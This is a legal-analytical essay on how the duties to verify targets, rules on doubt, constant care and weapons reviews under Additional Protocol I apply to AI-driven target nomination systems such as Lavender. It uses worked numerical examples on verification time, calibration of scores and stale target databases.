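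On Wolf's reading, the first case is easy, because preventing 60 mistaken attacks is worth 500 hours on almost any valuation. The second depends on what the analysts would otherwise be doing. If they would be hunting for launchers that are firing on their own troops, preventing six errors might not justify pulling them away. If they would be idle, the check takes almost no time from other work, and the army must still make it. The check may also reject some real targets. If it rejects 2% of them, then in the second case the army loses about 20 real targets to remove six errors. That is a military disadvantage, although staff could review the rejected targets.

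The number of mistaken strikes is a poor measure of civilian harm, because one may destroy an empty shed and another a block of flats. Staff cannot know in advance which nominations are wrong, but they can usually see which ones are in residential streets and spend their time checking those.

The duty to verify applies to each target, so it makes sense to assess the half-hour check for a single building too. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, checking any one nomination has a 6% chance of exposing a mistake. If 10 are wrong, the chance is 0.6%, or about one in 170. A commander about to destroy one building that has been on a list for weeks could hardly refuse to take half an hour for a one-in-170 chance of preventing an attack on civilians. The check seems burdensome only when 1,000 nominations arrive together. Whether it is feasible on Wolf's test may therefore depend on the size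 of the batch, which the attacker controls.

### When software makes checks cheap

AI can also do some of the checking. A tool could lay the newest image of each building beside the database record and mark what has changed, cutting the analyst's time per building from 30 minutes to three. Checking all 1,000 buildings would then take 50 hours. If that removes six errors, each takes a little over eight hours, the same as when the slower check removed 60. On Wolf's reading, a check that was debatable at 83 hours per error becomes very hard to refuse. On the other reading, the army can no longer cite a shortage of staff, because five analysts can finish in one long day. This assumes that the faster check still catches 60% of the errors. It may catch far fewer if it relies on the same images that caused the first system's errors.

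An army that owns such a tool has to use it. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing, which Wolf quotes, said that commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". Quéguiner says that Article 57 does not oblige anyone to possess sophisticated reconnaissance, but Kimberley Trapp, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, argues that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities they need, in line with their resources.

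Under Trapp's position, rich states must do more than poor ones. The position also stretches a definition that refers to the circumstances at the time of an attack, when it is too late to acquire new tools. But there is a good reason to stretch it. If the duty covered only tools an army already had, a wealthy army could invest heavily in software that finds targets, spend nothing on software that checks them, and then truthfully say that better checks were unavailable. Even without a general duty to acquire technology, that excuse is weak if the state has just paid for software that finds targets.

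### When the attacker sets the pace

Faster nomination makes it less feasible to check every target. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day can make 400 half-hour checks. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, the backlog of unchecked targets grows by 600 a day. The army can add analysts, attack fewer targets or shorten the check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, cites *+972*'s account that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system nominated in Gaza. At that speed, one analyst could check 1,000 nominations in under six hours.

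Armies want this speed and pay for it. The briefing describes Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so help double the army's lethality. American officials have credited AI with much of the pace of the strikes on Iran.

Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context, including operational constraints, but argues that lack of time is no excuse when the attacker's own choice of an AI-enabled method leaves too little time to verify targets. It supports this with legal scholarship, not a judgment or a treaty provision, so it is an argument about how to read the definition of feasible precautions. That definition refers to all the circumstances at the time, which, taken literally, include circumstances the attacker created.

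Wolf's stages of verification give the argument a firmer basis, because the duty to do everything feasible already applies at one of them, the choice of method. A commander who adopts a process that allows 20 seconds per person therefore has to justify the process itself, including whether a slower method, a bigger staff or a shorter list would have been feasible. It is not enough to point out on the day that 20 seconds was all anyone had. But Wolf counts slower operations as a military disadvantage, so an attacker may still argue, when justifying the choice of method, that the extra speed was worth the extra errors. Human Rights Watch would not allow that argument.

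One argument for speed is that some targets are fleeting. A rocket launcher that stops under a bridge may be gone in ten minutes, so the enemy's movements determine how much time staff have. Staff then turn to dynamic targeting, in which, according to Sari, a single cell often does all the verifying. Quéguiner accepts an accelerated analysis against criteria that staff have fixed beforehand, provided that the procedure still allows practical precautions. By the account Quéguiner relies on, collateral damage assessments in Iraq in 2003 usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance, but for sudden ones there was no time to be precise, and this often led to disproportionate bombing.

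A broader reply, based on military necessity, is that self-imposed time pressure should sometimes count when judging which precautions were feasible. An attacker nearly always chooses when to begin and how hard to press the attack. If such pressure never counted, an army on the offensive could hardly ever cite lack of time, even when a pause would let the enemy disperse its launchers and fire them at the advancing troops. Speed can protect soldiers, and ending a campaign sooner may also spare civilians.

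This argument is persuasive for the launchers but not for the rest of the list. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are mobile launchers and 950 are fixed buildings. Urgency may rule out the half-hour check for the 50 launchers, but it is no reason to skip the 475 hours of checks on the buildings. Staff could do that work before the first strike, because the attacker, unlike the enemy, knows when the war will start. A fixed building can also become urgent, for instance if rockets are due to leave a warehouse tonight, but then staff can say what they would lose by waiting.

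That test seems better than either side's general claim. Human Rights Watch goes too far if it means that a tempo the attacker chose can never count, but it is right about a tempo that only produces more strikes per day. A commander who counts delay as a military disadvantage should be able to name the harm it would cause in the case of this target, such as a launcher escaping or a unit being left under fire. Military necessity cannot then serve as a separate excuse, because the definition of "feasible" already takes military considerations into account.

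A good reason for omitting a check does not make an attack lawful. Wolf notes that the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. Quéguiner argues that bombing a target on mere suspicion that it is military automatically violates distinction. On this basis, Quéguiner finds it difficult to reconcile reported US strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 with the law, even though leaders on the move are very fleeting targets. The strikes relied on satellite telephone intercepts to locate people whose identity the attackers did not firmly know. If there is no time to find out who is in a building, the commander may have to let the target go.

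## How certain the attacker must be

Suppose staff have made every feasible check on the suspected rocket store and are still unsure what is inside. They have met the duty to verify, but the commander still has to decide whether to attack. Article 57 sets no level of certainty for that decision. Two other articles of the Protocol deal with doubt, one with doubt about people and the other with doubt about objects.

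### The rules on doubt

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute effectively to military action, the attacker must presume it is not.

The rule for objects covers only half of the definition of a military objective, the object's contribution to military action. The other half, a definite military advantage, can also be uncertain. Planners may know that enemy troops will cross a remote bridge but not whether destroying it would hamper them. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, treat military advantage as a second point on which an attacker needs enough certainty. They also think it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks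 on objects with no usual civilian purpose, although the rule's text does not mention such objects.

The diplomats who drafted these rules never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to presume this until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. Some delegates wanted an exception for objects in areas where the two sides were in contact and the safety of troops required it, but the final text doesn't include one.

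Read literally, the articles protect people and civilian objects whenever there is any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because armies have always attacked some targets despite doubt. For example, someone who appears to be a soldier could be a civilian wearing a borrowed jacket.

The duty to verify sets how much an attacker must do to identify a target, and the rules on doubt govern any uncertainty that remains. The law professor Adil Haque puts them in that order in *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Just Security article on an airstrike in Mosul, Iraq. In September 2015, a US-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. Intelligence reports had placed Islamic State fighters in an adjacent building. Drones had filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days, and the footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. In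 its report, the coalition called this "access control" and added that fighters would probably have hidden their weapons.

Unarmed men open gates at family homes as well as at safe houses, and Haque argues that evidence which fits both explanations equally well does not help verify a target. If the scene at the gate is equally likely at either place, an analyst who thought the chance of a safe house was 50% before watching should still think so afterwards. Ten more hours of similar footage might make the analyst feel surer, but it would not change the odds. The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque disagrees based on the published facts, but does not claim certainty because parts of the report are redacted.

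### From slight doubt to good faith

Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which has the most demanding wording, planners must call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Sari reports that many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Their criticism is fair if slight doubt is supposed to prevent an attack. But the commentary's wording is about seeking more information, which planners must do only as far as is feasible. On that reading, slight doubt is a reason to keep looking, and the commander needs a different standard for deciding whether to fire.

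When the UK ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule for people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The UK thus adopted for people something close to the exception that the drafters had left out for objects. Schmitt and Schauss point out that, with these caveats, whether a doubt is substantial depends partly on military circumstances. A British officer whose unit is under fire could act on weaker evidence than one reviewing a list at headquarters.

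Norway's manual permits an attack only if it is "more likely than not" that the person or object is a lawful target. This is the only national standard here that translates easily into a number, and that number, just over 50%, is low. If an army struck 1,000 targets, each with a 51% chance of being lawful, it would expect to hit about 490 people or objects that were not lawful targets. Norwegian staff who reached 51% would still have to make any further feasible check.

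According to Sari, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The French manual includes the phrase in its definition of positive identification. The American definition is similar, but Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating it as a legal threshold, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law as a matter of policy. In 2013, for example, the United States adopted "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. National positions also differ between documents. The Just Security essay gives the standard as "substantial doubt" for France and the United Kingdom and "any doubt" for Spain, whereas Sari relies on the French manual and on Spanish doctrine from 2022. The Netherlands appears to be stricter than either version of the French position. According to Haque, it gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty until there is proof to the contrary.

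The United States has changed its position since its 2015 Law of War Manual, which denied that customary law presumes civilian status and warned that such a presumption might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. American documents were not wholly consistent. Lawfare noted that an Army legal handbook did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law, but Schmitt and Schauss found that the United States had entered no reservation to the presumption that NATO's targeting doctrine applies to objects.

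In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders may still attack despite "some doubt", but they need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective and must have taken feasible precautions to verify it. They must also exercise professional judgment that is reasonable in the circumstances. There is no fixed standard of proof, but "mere speculation" is not enough. Being of military age, for instance, does not by itself make a man a target.

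Some American military lawyers disliked the change. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argued that it could endanger civilians and troops alike. Two contributors to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on a West Point law blog, objected to calling the rule a presumption. Schmitt replied in the same series that the word might make troops too cautious, but that training could reduce the risk. He thought it was harder to say when uncertainty makes an attack unlawful, and the revised manual gives commanders a good deal of latitude on that question. The US Department of Defense stressed when it announced the revision that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

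In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have well-based information before treating a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and described the army's burden as heavy. This requirement concerns the quality of the evidence more than the probability that it is right. An anonymous tip of a kind that is right nine times in ten might satisfy Norway's test and still not be well-based information about the person it names.

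Expert manuals do not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, calls the threshold "unsettled" and says only that attacking despite some doubt is not automatically a breach. A similar manual on air and missile warfare asks whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back, but this test gives attackers little help in deciding what is reasonable.

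### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a wrong decision would cause. The ICRC itself took a similar view in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. It listed the available intelligence, the urgency and the likely harm from an error as factors in how much doubt is acceptable.

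Schmitt and Schauss express this idea as an inequality. The value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, must exceed the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the chance of causing it. The chance of success has three parts: that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, that the weapon will kill or destroy it, and that its loss will have the desired effect on the enemy. The chance of unintended harm combines the risk of misidentification with the likelihood that the weapon will hit and destroy whatever is really there. They present the inequality as a way to think about uncertainty and warn against using it to calculate an answer.

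A simpler model shows what the idea implies. It is an illustration and not a rule of law. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, A the value of a correct strike and H the cost of a mistaken one. The expected gain from striking is p × A, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger only if

p > H / (A + H)

If a mistaken strike would do three times as much harm as a correct strike would do good, the probability that the strike is correct must exceed 75%. If it would do nine times as much harm, the probability must exceed 90%.

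The weapon can also change the threshold. Suppose planners think a building is a hardened command post, and their bomb has a 50% chance of destroying it if they are right but would certainly flatten it if it is an ordinary house. The expected gain is half as large, so with H at three times A, the probability that the building is a command post has to exceed about 86% instead of 75%.

One advantage of a moving threshold is that it requires more certainty for an attack on a block of flats than for one on a shed. Under a fixed standard of "more likely than not", 51% certainty is enough for both, even if a mistake about the flats would kill sixty people and a mistake about the shed would destroy some tools. The rule of proportionality may not protect the people in the flats, because planners who wrongly think the whole building is a barracks will not count its residents as civilians.

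The model can also set the threshold far too low. If planners judge the benefit of a correct strike to be four times the harm of a mistaken one, the threshold falls to 20%, and they could attack a building that is four times as likely to be civilian as military. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but that doesn't rule out such an attack, because a 20% estimate can rest on solid evidence. The formula therefore needs a separate limit. Schmitt and two other lawyers had suggested a suitable one in 2016. They would apply the presumption of civilian status at least where most of the evidence indicates that the target is civilian, or where the officer is not fairly confident that it is lawful.

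Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that attackers must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant. In later work, Haque explains that the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to support a belief. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Haque gives more weight to mistaken strikes, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. In the model, this would mean giving H extra weight. If a mistaken strike and a missed target would each lead to one death, equal weights give a threshold of 50%, while counting the wrongful killing three times gives 75%.

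Haque illustrates the scale with three armed men. If the men are not threatening anyone, a soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack many more. Haque also says soldiers must take whatever risks are necessary to reach the required certainty, so he gives the safety of troops less weight than the British declaration does.

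Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) objects on philosophical grounds. Ferzan would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more evidence for than against, and thinks that adding any extra weight for killing above that level counts the same consideration twice.

Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, borrows tiers of evidence from American law on searches and seizures. Enemy soldiers and equipment in conventional fighting require only reasonable suspicion. Objects that are normally civilian require probable cause, civilians taking part in hostilities require a preponderance of the evidence, and unconventional targets far from active fighting require something like clear and convincing proof. Tiers are easier to teach than a formula, but the commander has to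 know what kind of target this is before choosing one, and that is often in doubt. A man whom software has flagged as a militant would fall into the lowest tier if the software is right and into a much higher one if he is a civilian.

Another objection applies to every version of the sliding scale. The rules on doubt in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) do not mention military advantage, and the Protocol elsewhere forbids attacks on civilians however useful they might be. Schmitt and Schauss answer that the rule of proportionality already balances military and humanitarian considerations. But that rule concerns civilians harmed in an attack on a military objective. If the same balance is used to decide whether something is a military objective, the hoped-for advantage helps to establish that the target is military, even though there is no such advantage unless it is. A suspected leader's importance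 is a reason to look harder for him, but it does not make him more likely to be the man in the house.

This objection is strong against a scale with no minimum level of certainty, but weaker against Haque's version, in which military value can never justify attacking something that is probably civilian and the stakes mainly affect how much more evidence the attacker needs. Haque's version seems better, though no court or treaty has adopted it as a general rule. Even with that minimum, A and H have no agreed units, and the attacker assigns their values. The model also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, so a commander could use it only once no feasible checks remain.

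### What a score of 0.9 is worth

Suppose the nomination for the warehouse has a score of 0.9, and assume for now that the building really does have a 90% chance of being a lawful target at the moment of attack. The standards would lead to different decisions.

| Standard | What a true 90% chance would mean |
|---|---|
| Slight doubt (ICRC commentary) | One chance in ten is more than slight, so staff must seek more information |
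| Substantial doubt (United Kingdom) | Arguable, and the safety of troops may tip the balance |
| More likely than not (Norway) | Easily enough |
| Reasonable certainty (France, Spain) | Arguable, because neither state gives a number |
| Honest and genuine belief (United States) | Possibly enough, if the commander really holds the belief and has reasonable grounds for it |
| Well-based information (Israeli Supreme Court, on civilians taking part in hostilities) | By analogy, it depends on the evidence behind the number |
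| Simple model | Enough if a mistake costs three times A, but just short if it costs nine times A |

A more precise score would not settle the arguable cases, because they depend on what "substantial" and "reasonable" mean. It also would not satisfy the American or Israeli standards by itself, because a commander who sees only "0.9" has little basis for a belief about a particular warehouse.

In practice the score measures resemblance to a profile, which may not be a probability. Designers may have scaled it to run from 0 to 1 only for convenience. Likewise, a Lavender rating of 90 out of 100 need not have meant a 90% chance that someone was a militant. Such a rating can be useful for ranking people even if its absolute values mean nothing.

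A score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Among all nominations scored 0.9, about nine in ten should be real targets. Testers can check this by finding out how many past nominations with that score were real targets. If 700 out of 1,000 were, a score of 0.9 means a 70% chance in those conditions. That is still enough for Norway's standard, but too low for the simple model when H is three times A. Raw scores from machine-learning models are often too high, and engineers can correct them once they have results like these.

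It is hard to confirm during a war whether an AI system's target nominations were correct. After a strike, the evidence of what a building contained may be under the rubble, and an army rarely investigates the buildings it decided to spare. Testers may instead compare the nominations with earlier analysts' judgments, but this measures only how often the system agrees with the analysts, including when the analysts are wrong.

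Calibration also holds only for the question the testers asked. Suppose a well-calibrated 0.9 means a 90% chance that the warehouse held rockets on the day a satellite photographed it. If four in five such stores are still in use a month later, the chance that this one is a working rocket store by then is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that the crew will hit a similar building next door, the chance of striking a real rocket store falls to about 68%, although the screen still shows 0.9.

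Conditions can also change after engineers calibrate the system. They may have calibrated it on a front where the enemy hid rockets in isolated farm buildings, and the army may now be using it in a town full of bakeries and removal firms. Nominations with the same score will then be correct less often, partly because a smaller share of the buildings it examines are real targets.

Averages can hide this kind of difference even within a single test. If a system scores 1,000 nominations at 0.9 and 900 are correct, it looks perfectly calibrated. Yet if half the nominations are isolated sheds and half are warehouses in towns, the system could be right about 480 of the 500 sheds and only 420 of the 500 warehouses, or 84%. A commander deciding about a warehouse in a town should start from 84%, then ask what staff know about that warehouse that the system did not take into account.

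## Constant care before and after the nomination

Staff rely on other people's earlier work when they advise the commander about the warehouse. An analyst entered the building in a database, a contractor trained the software that picked it out, and somebody decided how often to update the records. None of them approved a strike, so they may not be among "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who bear the duty to verify under Article 57(2). But Article 57(1) sets out a duty to take constant care to spare civilians without specifying who bears it. That duty applies to military operations as a whole, including the work behind a nomination.

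### What constant care covers

The Protocol does not define constant care. Like the duty to verify, the duty of constant care is a duty of conduct. Armed forces must keep looking for ways their operations could harm civilians and try to reduce the danger, doing more as it grows. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "military operations" as any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, and the UK manual includes moving and deploying troops. An officer who sends ammunition lorries around a town instead of past its school is taking constant care, even though the move is not an attack.

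The duty of constant care very probably covers compiling a list of targets too. The law professor Asaf Lubin, in a post on the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, argues that the duty extends to gathering intelligence and managing data, even when contractors or civilian agencies do the work, provided they intend it to advance combat. He would judge an activity by how close it is to combat. A database of buildings to bomb is very close, unlike a payroll file.

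Lubin also thinks the duty applies in peacetime, which is harder to reconcile with a text about "the conduct of military operations". The question may matter little for target databases, because an army that compiles records in peacetime and uses them to choose targets on the first day of a war is using them in an operation. The duty then applies, and it is too late to make up for years of neglect.

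### A separate duty or a general principle

Lawyers disagree about whether constant care is a separate requirement or only an introduction to the detailed rules that follow it, as Voss (2025) notes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*. If it is only an introduction, a state can breach Article 57 only by breaking one of the detailed rules. The 1987 commentary gives this view some support, because it calls constant care a general principle and the later paragraphs its practical application. The wording is also so vague that a court might struggle to apply it on its own.

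The text supports a separate duty, because it says that constant care "shall" be taken and covers operations in general. Paragraph 1 would add almost nothing if it had force only through the later paragraphs, which already deal with attacks. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* similarly treats constant care and the specific precautions as obligations that an attacker must exhaust before and during any assessment of proportionality.

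The two views lead to different results when nobody has attacked yet. Suppose an army at war lets its target database become unreliable, and an inspector finds out before anyone uses it. If constant care is a separate duty, the state may already have breached it, but if it is only a principle, there is no breach until a planner relies on a bad record, at which point the duty to verify applies anyway. The disagreement therefore matters little for a commander who already has a nomination, and more for the people who maintain the system and never plan an attack.

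Customary status matters more here because the United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. Lubin says constant care is "definitively" custom and cites the *Kupreškić* judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which found that no state appeared to contest it. But that passage concerned Articles 57 and 58 together, so it is better evidence that the duty exists than that it extends to databases. Michael Schmitt, whom Lubin quotes, calls the customary status of Article 57(1) an open question and finds the provision's meaning uncertain in concrete situations. A roundtable speaker, giving personal views and not those of the Israeli military, also noted disagreement over how closely custom follows Article 57 (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021). According to Voss, the United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to reduce the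 risk to civilians. That duty is close to constant care, but not obviously as broad.

Even a separate duty would be hard to enforce against individuals. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia wrote in its Final Report, published by the tribunal (ICTY), that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, "not simple negligence". A database manager who falls behind with updates is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted for that crime, and any claim would be against the state.

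### Keeping target records current

Paragraph 29 of the same report contains the most useful statement about what an army must build. A commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. The committee called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute", and gave commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. It was advising a prosecutor on whether to open an investigation, so its report does not have the authority of a judgment. The committee based the requirement on the duty to verify, not on constant care, so it doesn't depend on how lawyers settle the status of Article 57(1).

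An intelligence system is hardly effective if it describes buildings as they were five years ago. Lubin gives the example of a weapons store that later becomes a kindergarten, and derives a duty of regular checks from the duty to verify and the duty of constant care. Voss notes that when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, none of the databases that planners used to check the target held the embassy's correct location. Outdated data also reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab.

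Keeping data current has the strongest legal basis of all the things an army must do to run a nomination system, because a target must qualify as a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time". But the law sets no interval for updates. Voss recommends reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information arrives, but lists this as good practice. Researchers whom Sari cites treat it as an open question how long an assessment made before launching an autonomous weapon stays valid.

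The duty to keep records current must include records about civilians. Voss reports that American commanders' priorities for collecting intelligence rarely cover civilian objects, so analysts collect less about them. A RAND Corporation study of the battle for Raqqa found that earlier US operations there had concentrated on terrorist leaders and not on understanding civilian life in the city. An army that updates its records of launchers every week but almost never updates its records of schools is likely to miss a barracks that has become a school.

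#### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose an armed force holds 200,000 target records and wants to revalidate each one every four years. At 250 working days a year, staff must review 200 records a day. If each review takes 30 minutes, the daily work takes 100 hours, which requires about 13 analysts working eight-hour days. An armed force able to plan attacks on 200,000 targets would find it hard to argue that assigning 13 analysts to review them is not feasible.

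Even if staff never fall behind, the average record will be two years old. If 2% of the sites stop being military objectives each year, about 8,000 records will be wrong at any time. If staff manage only 120 reviews a day, a full cycle takes six years and eight months. About 80,000 records will then be overdue and about 13,000 will be wrong.

When planners choose a few dozen targets by hand, they can reread each file and may notice an old date. Software can draw 1,000 nominations from the database in a day. If it does not account for the age of the records, about 400 of the 1,000 will come from overdue records, and about 65 will be wrong because the site has changed. At 120 reviews a day, the staff would need more than eight days to check that batch.

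The software can also make the problem harder to see. It may produce a nomination dated today from a record that nobody has opened for six years. If it uses the record's description as evidence, an old description can raise the score as much as a new one. If someone copied the record into a second database, the software may treat the two entries as independent sources that agree.

An army can improve matters without hiring anyone by reviewing some records more often than others. If 20,000 of the records are buildings in towns, reviewing them every year takes 80 reviews a day. With a capacity of 200 a day, that leaves 120 for the other 180,000 records, enough to review each of them every six years. Six years may be acceptable for a runway, which is unlikely to become a civilian site such as a school.

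The army could also stop the software from nominating any target whose record is overdue for review until someone has reviewed it. In the example above, this would hold back 400 of the 1,000 nominations, and a team that can do 200 reviews a day would clear them in two days. Most of the delay would affect fixed sites, where two days rarely matter. No treaty mentions such a block, but without it the commander may receive a target that nobody has verified for years, with nothing on the screen to show this.

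#### Connecting analysts' notes to the database

Suppose an analyst watching a warehouse reports that the vans outside belong to a bakery. If nobody links that report to the target database, the software will keep describing the building as a rocket store.

The legal basis for requiring such links is an inference. Article 57 doesn't mention them, but the committee's "effective" system must evaluate information as well as collect it. The army already has this information, so it would not have to risk a patrol or divert a drone to obtain it. The main military reason for keeping the two apart is secrecy, because the report might expose an informant. Even then, the database could show that an analyst disputes the entry and give a number to call. According to Voss, American intelligence standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain changes from earlier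 judgments. These standards are policy, not international law, but they are evidence that the work is practicable.

### Testing the software

Up-to-date records do not help much if the software misreads them. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that once a decision-support system becomes part of targeting, the duty to verify must include measures to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. This seems right wherever staff use the software's output to verify targets, because they then need grounds for trusting it.

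Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that an army cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. It also says that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess AI systems. Together, these claims might rule out almost every such system if read strictly. A more workable standard would be whether the army has tested the system enough for the particular use it intends.

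Those tests have to take place in conditions like those of the war, because a trait that marks fighters in one place may be ordinary in another. *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may use them heavily. Another system might classify groups of armed men as targets where people carry rifles for hunting or at festivals. A tool that estimates how many civilians are near a target may also fail to detect people in wheelchairs if few appear in its training data, and staff will then underestimate the harm.

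Bruun and Bo argue that using representative data and several layers of human checking may be a legal duty as well as good practice. They note that representative data has a drawback, because an army has to collect more information about local people. But they leave the specific requirements for states and experts to work out. The legal basis for some testing in realistic conditions is therefore fairly strong, but the basis for requiring any particular test or pass mark is weak.

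#### Whether Article 36 covers decision support

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Nomination software applies no force, so it is not a weapon by itself. But it could be a "means" of warfare, a term that covers equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability.

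Buchan (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that software is a means of warfare if it informs targeting, even when humans make the final decision. Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel would therefore need review, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not. Klonowska, whose 2020 article Buchan cites, implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare. She thinks they are at least methods of warfare, which is enough to require review because Article 36 also covers methods.

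This reading fits the purpose of the article. A system that proposes most of an army's targets can affect who dies more than a new type of bomb can, so it would be odd to review the bomb but not the system. However, the drafters did not define the article's terms, and states disagree about what they cover.

The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. For software to be part of a weapon system, it generally has to be integral to the weapon, like a sensor built into a missile. An older US Army regulation was narrower, limiting the term to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A nomination system that sends proposals to people, who then choose among many weapons, would probably fall outside both definitions. The United States also conducts reviews as a matter of policy, because it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls legal review the best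 way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that customary law requires it. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, yet fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan.

Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may also require a legal review, including by states outside the Protocol, because it obliges states to respect the law and ensure respect for it. The ICRC and Buchan both think it does. Buchan considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a review only before a state fields the technology and only against humanitarian law.

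A review can also go out of date. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, but not the continuous review that some states and scholars have proposed. Letting a nomination system track people to their homes would be a material change, but using the same software in a different city might not be, even though its errors could double. Constant care is most useful in the second case because it requires the army to notice that conditions have changed even if the software has not. The original reviewers could also limit the system's use to the conditions in which they had seen it tested.

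Reviewers may struggle to interpret test results. Buchan warns that when nobody can explain why a system performs well, its results may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too sceptical when a system has a long record in realistic conditions, but it is a fair warning about results from a different setting. Even a rigorous review only establishes that an army can use the software lawfully, and does not verify a particular target, such as a warehouse.

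### Training operators and correcting errors

The Protocol expressly requires states to include humanitarian law in military instruction, and commanders to make sure their troops know their obligations. It doesn't mention training in software. Any duty to provide that training has to come from the duty to verify, since reviewers who cannot interpret a nomination cannot check it. The duty to verify strongly supports requiring basic competence, but gives little support for requiring any particular course.

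Even ordinary words can mislead an untrained operator. Voss reports that American intelligence standards let an analyst call something "likely" when its chance is only 55%, and that operations staff use different terms for certainty. An operator who reads "likely rocket store" as "almost certainly a rocket store" could pass on a claim that the analyst never made. Voss also cites research that found that knowing about cognitive biases is not enough to overcome them. Training therefore works better with a procedure, such as requiring the reviewer to name another explanation for the evidence and look for facts that would support it. For the warehouse, the reviewer might write "bakery" and check for a delivery schedule.

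Correcting known errors has a stronger basis. An army that knows of a fault and keeps using the system unchanged is not taking constant care in any ordinary sense. The ICTY committee's tolerance of a few failures makes sense for planners and aircrews, whose mistakes may have separate causes, but a software fault can produce the same mistake whenever the same pattern appears. If a strike turns out to have hit a bakery because the system associates night-time vans with rockets, staff should find every pending nomination that relies on that association.

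The army can do this only if it learns about its mistakes. Article 57 does not expressly require an investigation after every strike, so a general duty to look for errors has a weaker basis than a duty to correct known ones. Even so, an army that never looks will have trouble showing that its intelligence system is effective.

### When new information contradicts a nomination

Suppose the commander has approved the strike on the warehouse and the crew is on its way. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective. This has probably become apparent to a drone operator who sees families queuing for bread at the door, but it may not have to one who sees a man carry out a single sack.

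Sari argues that the duty to verify lasts until someone has identified the actual target, even though the wording might suggest that anything less than an obvious mistake can be ignored once an attack is under way. On this reading, a serious new doubt before the crew fires still calls for any feasible check, which often means suspending the attack while somebody looks again.

A high score does not justify dismissing information that the software did not consider. Suppose the chance of a rocket store was 90%, and the scene at the door is nine times as likely at a bakery as at a rocket store. The chance is now 50%, but the screen will still show 0.9 unless someone enters the observation into the system.

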